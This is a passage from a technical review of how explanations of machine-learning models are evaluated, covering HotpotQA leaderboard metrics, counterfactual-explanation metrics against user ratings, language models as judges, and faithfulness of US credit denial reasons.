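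The crowdworkers' facts did better on the other measures. Participants rated them 6.2 for utility and 6.1 for consistency, and took 41 seconds per question. With every sentence as the explanation, the ratings were 5.6 and 5.0, and participants took 75 seconds.

S2G-large is the other system that Schuff and colleagues highlight. It is fifth on joint-F1 and third on usability but only twelfth on LocA, just below a system with random answers that scored 0.12. S2G-large's low LocA is hard to reconcile with its result on the HotpotQA leaderboard, where it matched both the crowdworkers' answer and their facts exactly for 45.8 per cent of questions. The crowdworkers' answers are nearly always inside their facts, so S2G-large should have a LocA of at least about 0.3. Perhaps its answers differ from the source text in small ways, such as capitalisation, that affect LocA but not the leaderboard score.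 If so, the conflict between the rankings would mostly be the result of a technical error.

The criteria do agree on the best of the submitted systems, FE2H on ALBERT, which beats the other nine on joint-F1, LocA and usability.

### Has joint-F1 become less valid?

According to Goodhart's law, joint-F1 should become a worse measure as researchers aim at it, and they do. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) introduced SAE, one of the ten systems, and treats the joint scores as the overall measure of performance. The researchers adjusted SAE's settings on one set of questions and submitted the version that did best.

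A system could also exploit regularities in the data. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that 70.4 per cent of the training questions have exactly two supporting facts, and that 60 per cent of supporting facts are the first sentence of a paragraph. A system that found the right two paragraphs and always cited their first sentences would have a supporting-fact F1 of roughly two thirds, about the same as the original 2018 baseline, without checking whether those sentences supported its answer.

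To test whether the correlation between joint-F1 and users' ratings declined over time, Schuff and colleagues calculated it for systems submitted in overlapping 12-month windows from January 2019 to January 2022. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weaker and in some cases negative. They conclude that Goodhart's law affects today's leaderboards.

The leaderboard's submission dates show that each window contains little data. Each window in the table below ends at the start of its last month.

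| Window | Systems | Joint-F1 | Average usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 to Jan 2020 | GRN, SAE, HGN | 0.58–0.71 | 68.3–90.0 |
| Jul 2019 to Jul 2020 | SAE, HGN, Longformer, IRC | 0.59–0.73 | 83.3–90.0 |
| Jan 2020 to Jan 2021 | Longformer, IRC, AMGN | 0.59–0.74 | 83.3–86.7 |
| Jul 2020 to Jul 2021 | AMGN, S2G-large, Text-CAN | 0.66–0.74 | 86.7–88.3 |
| Jan 2021 to Jan 2022 | S2G-large, Text-CAN | 0.66–0.72 | 86.7–88.3 |

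(The first window also contains DecompRC, which returns only answers and has no official joint-F1.)

With five participants per system, each correlation is based on 10 to 20 people. The range of scores also shrinks. In the first window, GRN is much worse than HGN on both joint-F1 and usability, so the two measures agree easily. In the fourth, the highest and lowest usability totals differ by only two points out of a possible 120. When systems are this similar, the correlation can fall to zero or below even if the score is as valid as before.

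One published rating may also have distorted the results. AMGN has the highest joint-F1 in the third and fourth windows, but its rating for answer correctness is 0.9 out of 2, lower than the 1.0 for random answers. Longformer was rated 1.9, although its answers match the crowdworkers' less closely than AMGN's do. The 0.9 was probably left on a scale from 0 to 1, and it would have lowered the correlations if it was used in that form.

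FE2H on ALBERT is a counterexample to the decline. It is the most recent of the ten systems, submitted on 28 January 2022, and has the highest joint-F1 and the highest usability. If it were added to the last window, joint-F1 and average usability would agree perfectly.

The study therefore shows that joint-F1 is not much help in choosing between the later systems, but it does not show that aiming for high joint-F1 scores caused this. To test that explanation, researchers would need to collect users' ratings for many more systems from each period and compare early and late systems across a similar range of joint-F1 scores.

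### Ranking by Pareto fronts

Schuff and colleagues recommend checking automatic scores against people's responses, repeating the check from time to time, and collecting comments as well as ratings. For example, one participant commented that a question was about two players but the system had answered for only one. This comment suggested a new score for how well an answer fits its question. They also want leaderboards to stop combining scores, because an average hides which quality improved, and the qualities may have different scales or matter to different people.

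Instead, they rank systems by *Pareto fronts*. A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Removing the first front and repeating the process gives the second front, and so on. Here is an invented example with two scores, where higher is better:

| System | Helpfulness | Speed | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
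| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 |

An average would rank B above A by 0.70 to 0.65. The fronts let users choose between A and B themselves, since some may care more about helpfulness than speed. They still rule out C for anyone who cares only about these two qualities, because B is better on both. No one has to choose weights, which avoids a problem with the weighted averages discussed earlier.

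Schuff and colleagues applied this to six human measures: usability, mental effort, utility, consistency, answer correctness and completion time. Eight of the 15 systems were in the first front. One was IRC, which ranked 63rd on the official leaderboard but had one of the highest utility ratings.

Another was the system that gave random answers with the crowdworkers' facts. It had the lowest consistency rating, 2.1, and a usability of 20.8 out of 100. It reached the first front because no other system took both less time and less mental effort. Participants could probably see quickly that its answers were wrong, and they rated its explanations fairly useful for deciding this, at 5.4. Its facts have some value, but nobody looking for a question-answering system would want it. A minimum standard for each score would exclude it, though someone would have to choose the standards.

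The fronts also treat every difference as real, however small. To one decimal place, HGN equals or beats IRC and Text-CAN on all six measures, yet all three are in the first front. IRC and Text-CAN must be there because of differences too small to appear in the published table, which mean little with five participants per system.

Adding more scores makes it easier to reach the first front. If the invented system D were the best on a third score, it would join A and B there despite its poor results on the other two. Suppose 15 systems had six independent random scores. The chance that one system beats another on all six is 1 in 64, so each system would have on average 14/64, or about 0.22, rivals that beat it on every score. Luck alone would therefore put at least 78 per cent of the systems in the first front on average. With enough scores, nearly all of them would be there, and the ranking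 would barely distinguish between them. Steinle had the same problem when he filtered language models this way.

Schuff and colleagues acknowledge this and advise adding scores only when there are enough systems to compare. They also accept that optimising a single score could put a system in the first front. In their view, the achievement that matters is creating a new front ahead of all existing systems, which no one can do by improving one score alone. None of the ten submitted systems managed this on the human measures. Even with FE2H on ALBERT, the clear winner on usability, participants took almost twice as long per question as with Longformer.

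## Counterfactual explanations: can combined metrics predict people's ratings?

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have to differ for the model's output to change. The refused applicant might read that the bank would have approved her loan if her debt payments had been 37 per cent of her income instead of 48. Researchers usually grade such explanations on several automatic metrics, so they are a good test of whether a combination of metrics can match users' ratings better than joint-F1 did on HotpotQA.

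### Two ways to get the loan

The bank's model deducts one point for each percentage point of debt, so cutting debt from 48 to 37 per cent would raise the applicant's score from 49 to 60, the pass mark. If the model also adds two points for each year in the same job, she could instead reach 60 by cutting debt to 43 per cent and staying in her job for three more years.

Four metrics are common for comparing such candidates:

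- **Validity:** whether the output really changes. The bank can check this by running the altered application through the model.
- **Proximity:** the distance between the altered input and the original. It is usually the sum of the changes, after scaling each feature. If debt varies by 50 percentage points among applicants and time in the job by 40 years, the debt-only candidate is 11/50 = 0.22 from the original, and the mixed one is 5/50 + 3/40 = 0.175.
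- **Sparsity:** the number of features that change.
- **Closeness to real data:** the average distance from the altered input to the most similar real records. The figures below assume that few past applicants combined heavy debt with a long time in one job.

| Metric | Better | Debt only | Debt and job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proximity | Low | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Sparsity | Low | 1 | 2 |
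| Closeness | Low | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The mixed candidate requires a smaller total change, while the debt-only candidate changes fewer features and looks more like a real applicant. Anyone who combines these metrics has to decide how much gain in proximity justifies changing an extra feature. The applicant may care instead about which changes she can make soon. She might be able to pay off a car loan next month, but she can't speed up three years of employment, and none of the four metrics measures that difference.

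### Seven metrics and 167 people

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared automatic metrics with people's ratings of the same counterfactuals. They trained models on three public datasets, which they chose partly because lay people can understand the features. One model classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, another sorted people into seven obesity levels, and the third predicted heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with a standard method and selected 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease.

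They computed proximity, sparsity and closeness for each one, plus four other metrics:

- **Diversity:** how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- **Oracle score:** the probability that the original model gives to the new class, multiplied by the probability that a separately trained model gives to it.
- **Trust score:** how much nearer the counterfactual is to real records of the new class than to records of any other class. Despite the name, it does not measure anyone's trust.
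- **Completeness:** the share of the importance of SHAP's top five features that belongs to features the counterfactual changes.

Some of these metrics conflict by definition. In the loan example, SHAP gave debt 18 points of importance, time in the job 4 and income 2. The debt-only candidate has a completeness of 18/24, or 0.75, and the mixed one 22/24, or 0.92. Changing an additional feature never reduces completeness but always worsens sparsity.

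Each of the 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants saw a table with the original and altered values side by side. They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"). The answers to the five questions rose and fell together, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into a combined rating. (The accuracy question is an odd component, because it concerns the model's prediction, and most people can't tell from a table whether a mushroom is poisonous.)

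Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the combined rating, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1, partly because opposing correlations in different datasets cancelled out. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive ones, between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

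Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The true preferences may be the opposite, because low scores on the questionnaire meant approval and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. Understandability has the lowest average score, 1.87, which makes sense for simple tables if low scores still mean approval. If the correlations also use unreversed scores, people preferred the opposite of what was reported for both datasets. Either way, the correlation for diversity changes sign between the datasets, so no fixed weight for diversity could suit both.

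### Why more metrics made the predictions worse

People who report several metrics side by side often assume that the metrics together come closer to what users value. To test this, Liedeker and colleagues trained five types of statistical model to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. They fitted each model on four fifths of a dataset's counterfactuals, predicted the ratings of the rest, and scored the predictions with *R*², which is negative when guessing the average rating would have done better.

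The average *R*² was −1.25 for linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of the metrics, and −0.47 for random forests, the most successful type of model. The paper illustrates the pattern with satisfaction ratings for heart disease, where random forests did much better than usual. Their best combination used three metrics and had an *R*² of 0.33, and their best result fell steadily as the number of metrics rose from four to seven. Linear regression improved slightly up to four metrics and then got sharply worse, and its *R*² stayed below zero throughout.

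This result is directly relevant to composite scores, but it has two possible causes. The extra metrics may have contained nothing relevant to the ratings, or there may have been too few counterfactuals to estimate the metrics' weights well. With 25 counterfactuals, each model was trained on 20. A standard formula for normally distributed data implies that adding one metric made of random numbers to a linear regression on 20 cases raises its expected squared error by about 6 per cent. Adding three raises it by about 20 per cent, and adding seven by about 64 per cent. A slightly informative metric could therefore also make predictions worse, because estimating its weight could add more error than the metric's information removes.

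The negative averages may also make the predictions look worse than they were. Common software calculates *R*² separately for each held-out group and averages the results. Each group had only five or six counterfactuals, and *R*² compares the predictions with the group's own average, which nobody could know in advance. If Liedeker and colleagues used this method, guessing the average of the training ratings would have scored about −0.5, close to what the random forests scored.

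Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that they could reliably detect only large effects. To detect an *R*² of 0.15 with seven metrics, they would have needed about 89 counterfactuals per dataset instead of 25 or 30. They argue that a metric good enough to replace people's ratings would show a large effect. That is fair, so the study is good evidence against replacing ratings with these metrics, but weaker evidence that the metrics contain no useful information.

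Giving every metric the same weight would avoid the estimation problem. But if the seven metrics were uncorrelated with one another, the published correlations imply that the score's correlation with the combined rating would be at most about 0.34, even if each metric were scored so that higher values went with higher ratings. A correlation of that size would account for about 12 per cent of the variation in the rating.

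The counterfactuals were also similar in quality. All were valid and came from a method designed to produce plausible inputs close to the original. Their average combined ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale, which left little variation for any metric to predict. The metrics might do better at separating good counterfactuals from terrible ones.

### Predicting satisfaction from other ratings

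People's satisfaction with a counterfactual explanation can be predicted from their ratings of its other qualities. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), people rated 30 counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. A linear model based on the seven other ratings predicted satisfaction with an *R*² of 0.72, even for counterfactuals it had not been trained on. The most important predictors were feasibility (whether the suggested changes are realistic) and trust (the belief that the changes would bring about the desired outcome). An extra point on either raised predicted satisfaction by about 0.36 points.

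This was an easier task than predicting ratings from computed metrics. The same person gave all eight ratings of a counterfactual at about the same time, so a good overall impression would have raised most of them together. Domnich and colleagues had also deliberately made some counterfactuals very bad. Still, the importance of feasibility suggests one reason the seven automatic metrics failed. As in the loan example, they measure how much an input has to change but not whether the person can change it.

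### A language model as the judge

A language model can rate an explanation's feasibility or clarity directly, at much lower cost than a user study. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, had language models predict whether people's average rating of a counterfactual was low, medium or high. GPT-4 was right up to 63 per cent of the time without special training, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Smaller models reached 85 per cent after training on part of the survey. *Trust* remained difficult to predict, and the largest model got it right only half the time on counterfactuals that were not in the training data.

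Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, extended this approach to five explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions:

- perceived simplicity;
- clarity;
- task adequacy, or whether it contains enough information to judge the prediction;
- trust calibration, or whether it helps the reader trust the model neither too much nor too little;
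- actionability, or whether it helps the reader take the right next step;
- transparency about the model's inner workings;
- faithfulness to the model's reasoning;
- overall interpretability.

GPT-5.4 rated every explanation four times, with instructions to act as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or a non-technical end user. The role greatly affected some ratings. For example, GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points higher on average as a developer than as an end user.

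To validate GPT-5.4's ratings, Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 people online to rate explanations of two models' predictions about whether one telephone customer would leave. The main comparison used four text explanations, two from SHAP and two from DiCE. Each was rated on eight dimensions, which gave 32 average ratings from people to compare with 32 from GPT-5.4. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.693.

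Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged GPT-5.4's ratings over the four roles before comparing them with people's, so the 0.693 doesn't show whether real managers would agree with GPT-5.4 playing a manager.

### What the 0.693 measures

A correlation over all 32 pairs mixes two kinds of agreement. GPT-5.4's ratings might match people's ratings on which explanation is clearer, or only in scoring explanations higher for clarity than for transparency. On average, GPT-5.4 rated all the text explanations 5.70 for clarity and 3.03 for transparency.

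An invented example with two explanations shows how much this can matter:

| Rating | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of A | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Clarity of B | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Transparency of A | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Transparency of B | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The language model prefers B on both dimensions where people prefer A, yet the rank correlation across all the ratings is 0.6. With four explanations and eight dimensions, a language model could reverse people's order on every dimension and still have a correlation of 0.97, as long as the ratings for different dimensions didn't overlap.

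Someone choosing between explanations needs the correlation within each dimension. Fleischhauer and colleagues report these too, but each depends on only four explanations. The correlation was 1 for perceived simplicity and transparency, and 0.8 for faithfulness. If there are no ties, random rankings of four items reach 0.8 or more one time in six. For actionability the correlation was −0.894, so GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. This is a particular problem for counterfactuals, because actionability is supposed to be their main advantage. Across the whole study, GPT-5.4 rated DiCE the most actionable of the five methods.

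One of the published prompts contains a DiCE explanation for a customer who the model predicts will stay. The first of its three counterfactuals adds online backup, although another entry still lists the customer as having no internet service. It also raises total charges from about 221 to 8,285. The counterfactual may well be valid, but no real customer could match it.

The results of the two studies are compatible. Liedeker and colleagues correlated metrics with ratings of one quality at a time, so their correlations correspond to those within each dimension of XAI-Arena, not to the 0.693. The predictors also differ. A language model receives the same text as the participants and was trained on a great deal of human writing, so it is more likely to reproduce their impressions than a distance formula is.

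Fleischhauer and colleagues present XAI-Arena as a way to screen many explanations before a study with people, not to replace the study. They also oppose reducing explanation quality to one score, because no method came first on all eight dimensions.

### Rating faithfulness without the model

GPT-5.4 rated faithfulness without being able to run the model being explained. Its prompt included the explanation method, the type of model, the prediction, some of the customer's details and the explanation. Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with an ablation test. If the ratings tracked faithfulness, they should have risen with the test results, but the correlation was −0.127.

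The ratings correlated much more strongly with measures of stability, at up to 0.749. Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that this could reflect a difference between the two methods, because SHAP was more stable than LIME and also got higher faithfulness ratings, by an average of 2.23 points from GPT-5.4.

The choice among the five methods accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in rated faithfulness. GPT-5.4 may have rated the methods by their reputations, which it could have learned from published papers, instead of judging each explanation. Adding a chart of the same explanation raised the ratings on every dimension, including faithfulness, although a chart doesn't change how well the explanation matches the model. A simple test would be to give GPT-5.4 the same attributions under the names SHAP and LIME, or to shuffle them as Selbæk and Hammer did, and see whether the ratings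 change.

Asking a second language model does not solve the problem. Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated the ratings with Claude Opus 4.7, whose faithfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.707 with GPT-5.4's, but both models may have learned the same reputations. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested 42 language models as judges of text in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 to 66 per cent as much as people agreed with one another. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a checkable answer.

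The gap between automated scores and people's ratings can be wider when the raters are experts. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether extracts from human-rights cases were sufficient to explain a predicted outcome. The models showed at best fair agreement with a legal expert, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for even that result to be reliable.

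### False and unwelcome counterfactuals

Ratings from people have the same limitation. Suppose the bank told the applicant that cutting her debt to 40 per cent would have been enough. This is false, because her score would have been 57. But she would need to cut her debt less than under the true figure of 37 per cent, so she might well find the false explanation more feasible and more satisfying. The bank could find the mistake by running the model once, but participants who saw only the explanation could not, however many took part.

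Researchers often use only valid counterfactuals or tell raters whether the counterfactuals are valid. All the counterfactuals in Liedeker and colleagues' study were valid, so the study could not show whether people notice invalid ones. The XAI-Arena prompt describes the changes as ones that would alter the model's output. *iFlip* (2026) uses a language model to judge altered texts and includes in the prompt whether the explained model's prediction changes. These choices are sensible, but they mean that high ratings in these studies are not evidence of validity.

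People may also dislike a counterfactual because it accurately reveals that a model is unfair. The survey by Domnich and colleagues included recommendations involving gender or age in order to produce low fairness ratings, and every counterfactual rated low for fairness was also rated low for satisfaction. Suppose the bank's model would have approved the applicant if she were a man. A counterfactual that showed this would be valid, change only one feature and be extremely useful to an auditor. But the explanation about debt would probably rate higher on a composite score designed to predict satisfaction.

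One alternative is to test whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did this with GPT-4.1 as the reader. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 made a prediction for 61 per cent of new questions without an explanation and 76 per cent with one, but the share of those predictions that were correct rose only from 73 to 77 per cent. The explanations mostly made GPT-4.1 guess more often, which a satisfaction rating could not have shown.

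Another approach is to require an explanation to pass separate tests. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, trained a filter that withholds a prediction when its explanation is poor. In their main experiments, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, so an unfaithful explanation failed however convincing it was. The filter separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.99 on five datasets. However, the researchers simulated the human judgements of plausibility, and the filter's inputs included the same faithfulness and stability measurements that helped define a good explanation.

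## Credit denial notices: what the explanation says and what the applicant needs to know

Anyone who requires an explanation to pass separate tests, as Stradiotti and colleagues did, has to choose the tests. United States law makes part of that choice for credit refusals by requiring lenders to give the principal reasons accurately. But there are several ways to measure accuracy, and the reasons that score best for the same refusal can differ from one measure to another.

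### The duty to give reasons

The duty to explain a credit denial dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The detailed rules are in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons for a denial must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender also can't just tell her that she missed the pass mark, because the regulation, as quoted on BankersOnline, treats that as insufficient.

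The rules are otherwise lenient. They don't require a specific number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify two purposes behind credit denial notices. One is to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the reasons are faithful, since a lender could otherwise refuse someone because of her race and blame her debts. The other is to educate applicants about where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct mistakes in their records.

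The duty remains in force after two recent changes in CFPB guidance. In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued circulars confirming that the duty applies in full when creditors use complex algorithms. In the second, which Compliance Alliance reposted, the CFPB warned that vague or overly broad reasons do not comply. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The statute and the commentary on Regulation B did not change.

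In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that harmed one group more than others, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. The CFPB's summary page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists this and other changes but still includes notices of refusal among the topics the regulation covers. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left in place both the duty to notify and the ban on deliberately treating people differently, which is the kind of discrimination the notices mainly deter.

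Two groups of organisations have sued over the rule. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that written arguments in the first case will continue until January 2027. The second case began in October 2026, and Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reported in November that the new rule was still in effect.

### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

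The CFPB's commentary doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the principal reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

The two methods can rank the same reasons differently. Here are invented scores for another applicant at the bank, where the pass mark is 60. In this example, people who only just pass tend to have heavier debts than the average applicant but slightly higher incomes.

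| Factor | This applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Income | 18 | 25 | 26 |
| Time in job | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 48 | 65 | 60 |

Compared with all applicants, she lost ten points on debt and seven on income, so debt is the main reason for the denial. Income becomes the main reason if she is compared with people who barely passed, because she lost eight points on income and four on debt. The choice of comparison group makes little difference here because the bank can list both reasons, but with a model that uses fifty factors, it might produce two quite different lists of the top four reasons.

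SHAP matches the second method, at least for a linear model with independent features, because both measure each factor against the average applicant. An auditor who compared a notice based on the first method with SHAP's attributions might mark the notice as unfaithful, even though the bank had followed the commentary exactly.

### Three definitions of a faithful explanation

Shanklin and colleagues begin with three metrics that researchers use for faithfulness. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the decision being explained, such as the probability it assigns to refusing application *x*, and let *R* be the features an explanation selects.

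- **Sufficiency** is *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept). Lower is better, because the selected features should be enough to support the decision.
- **Comprehensiveness** is *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed). Higher is better, because the decision should depend on the selected features.
- **Infidelity**, which Saifullah and colleagues also tested, applies to attributions, φ, instead of a selection. It is the average squared error (φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])² over random changes *I* to the input, so lower is better.

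The first two were designed for text, where a tester can delete words. With a loan application, the tester has to replace the "removed" factors with other values, such as those of an approved applicant.

Suppose a model uses three factors, A, B and C, and gives an application a 0.90 probability of refusal. The bank wants to know whether A or C is the better one-word explanation.

| Factor | Only this kept | This removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
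|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A is better on sufficiency and C is better on comprehensiveness. This can happen if B adds nothing to A but greatly strengthens C. A alone supports a refusal more strongly than C alone, but removing A barely helps the applicant because B and C together still give a refusal probability of 0.85.

Combining the metrics does not resolve the conflict, because the ranking depends on the weights, as it did with the Madagascar scores. If we subtract sufficiency from 1 so that higher is better, C scores 0.40 and A scores 0.375 with equal weights, but with 60 per cent of the weight on sufficiency, A scores 0.44 and C scores 0.42. Neither total measures anything the bank or the applicant would want to know.

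Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also conflict with both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They construct a model with four features and an original score of 20, and compare three sets of attributions. They calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the two highest-ranked features in each set.

| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
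|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one metric. The first has zero infidelity because its numbers exactly match how far the score falls when each feature is removed alone. But its sufficiency is very poor, because keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1 out of 20. Removing features 3 and 4 produces the same input, so the same low score gives the third explanation excellent comprehensiveness.

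The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. Still, the example only proves that such conflicts are possible. They may be uncommon in practice, and in the experiments by Saifullah and colleagues five of the nine faithfulness metrics agreed strongly.

### The choices inside a faithfulness score

To find out where such conflicts come from, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight faithfulness metrics in a common form. Each metric compares the model's score for the original input with its scores for altered inputs, assesses each comparison, and combines the assessments into one number. Anyone who designs a metric therefore has to decide which comparisons to make, what counts as success, and how to combine the results.

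Choosing comparisons involves deciding which features to alter and what values to replace them with. The table above shows the effect of the replacement values, since the main reason for the applicant's denial differs depending on whether she is compared with the average applicant or with people who just passed.

Which changes a metric counts can matter just as much. Comprehensiveness counts only a fall in the score for the original decision, while another metric, *prediction gap on important features*, counts a change in either direction. The first applicant, who scored 49, had lost two points for her income and gained four for her eight years in the same job. Under the second metric, time in the job looks twice as important as income. Listing it as a reason for denial would be absurd, because it was the one thing in her favour. She might not even notice the mistake, since the bank is allowed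 to write "time in job" without saying whether it was too long or too short.

Most of the eight metrics aggregate by averaging, but one takes the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. If the bank doubled every number in its explanation and told the applicant that debt had lowered her score by 36 points instead of 18, the correlation would still be perfect, but infidelity would penalise the error. The error is acceptable in a notice that lists reasons without numbers, but not in one that tells people how many points they lost.

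### Why the metric depends on the purpose

Shanklin and colleagues favour the view that faithfulness metrics disagree because the requirement itself is incomplete. The metrics might instead reflect rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or measure the same thing with different amounts of error. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but we can only judge the accuracy of a definite claim, and a list of features isn't one. In a denial notice, "debt and income" could mean that the refusal depended on these factors or that they were enough to cause it. Attributions could be predictions of what would happen if each factor changed, a ranking of the factors, or just a selection of the top few. What an explanation claims depends on what people use it for, so Shanklin and colleagues think researchers have to justify their choice of metric by that use.

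Agreement between metrics may be a poor test of validity unless the metrics are meant to check the same claim. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for example, can both be good measures and still rank explanations in opposite orders.

The paper's evidence for a shared idea of faithfulness is partly a result of how the eight metrics were chosen. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so none could reflect the rival view that a faithful explanation has to follow the model's internal computation. The paper also excludes ROAR, which retrains the model. It therefore limits its conclusion to metrics that test a fixed model by altering its inputs. Its argument about incomplete claims is stronger because it doesn't depend on the choice of metrics.

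### A bank's method for selecting reasons

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a method that researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed in 2022 and that the bank later applied to patent. The method groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among the factors, as SHAP does. The notice gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for denial.

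The scores are *log-odds* of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent probability of default, and higher scores are worse for the applicant.

The method leaves the choice of reference open. In their demonstration, the Wells Fargo researchers used a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the pass mark, because a notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, and should show her where she fell short of qualifying, not every way she differs from an excellent borrower. They also point to the first method in the CFPB's commentary, which uses people who just passed. But the second method, which uses all applicants, is equally lawful, so the notice's educational purpose supports their argument more than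 the regulation does.

### When the largest shares give the wrong advice

The other difficulty is what to do when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has four problems on her record:

- a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning that she is using much of her available credit, which together add 4 to the log-odds but add nothing separately;
- late payments, which add 3;
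- many recent enquiries about her credit, which add 2.5.

The method splits the joint effect equally, as SHAP did with debt and income, so utilisation and credit history get 2 each. A notice with two reasons will therefore list late payments and enquiries. But fixing either utilisation or credit history would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either listed problem.

The difference could decide whether she gets the loan. Suppose her log-odds of default are 2.5, which is a 92 per cent chance, and the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent. Normal utilisation would reduce her chance of default to 18 per cent, low enough to qualify. Clearing up the late payments would reduce it only to 38 per cent, and removing the enquiries only to 50 per cent. If the high utilisation figure is a credit agency's mistake, she could get the loan by having it corrected, but the notice gives her no reason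 to check the figure.

The three earlier definitions help to explain what has gone wrong. The table compares possible notices, using log-odds instead of probabilities.

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of shares | Added by these two alone | Removed by fixing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, enquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Utilisation, late payments | 5 | 3 | 7 |

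The bank's method chooses the first notice, which is also the best on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness favours the third, because it measures what the applicant could gain by fixing the problems. (Credit history and late payments would do equally well, but nobody can lengthen a credit history overnight.)

The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect to avoid counting it twice. If the bank counted each factor's individual effect in full, the four effects would add up to 13.5, although the applicant's log-odds are only 9.5 above the reference. Splitting the effect is a sensible way to divide responsibility for the score, but the regulation requires lenders to give the principal reasons and doesn't define those as the largest shares of responsibility. A lender could avoid the problem here by listing all four reasons, but real models usually have many more factors than fit in a notice.

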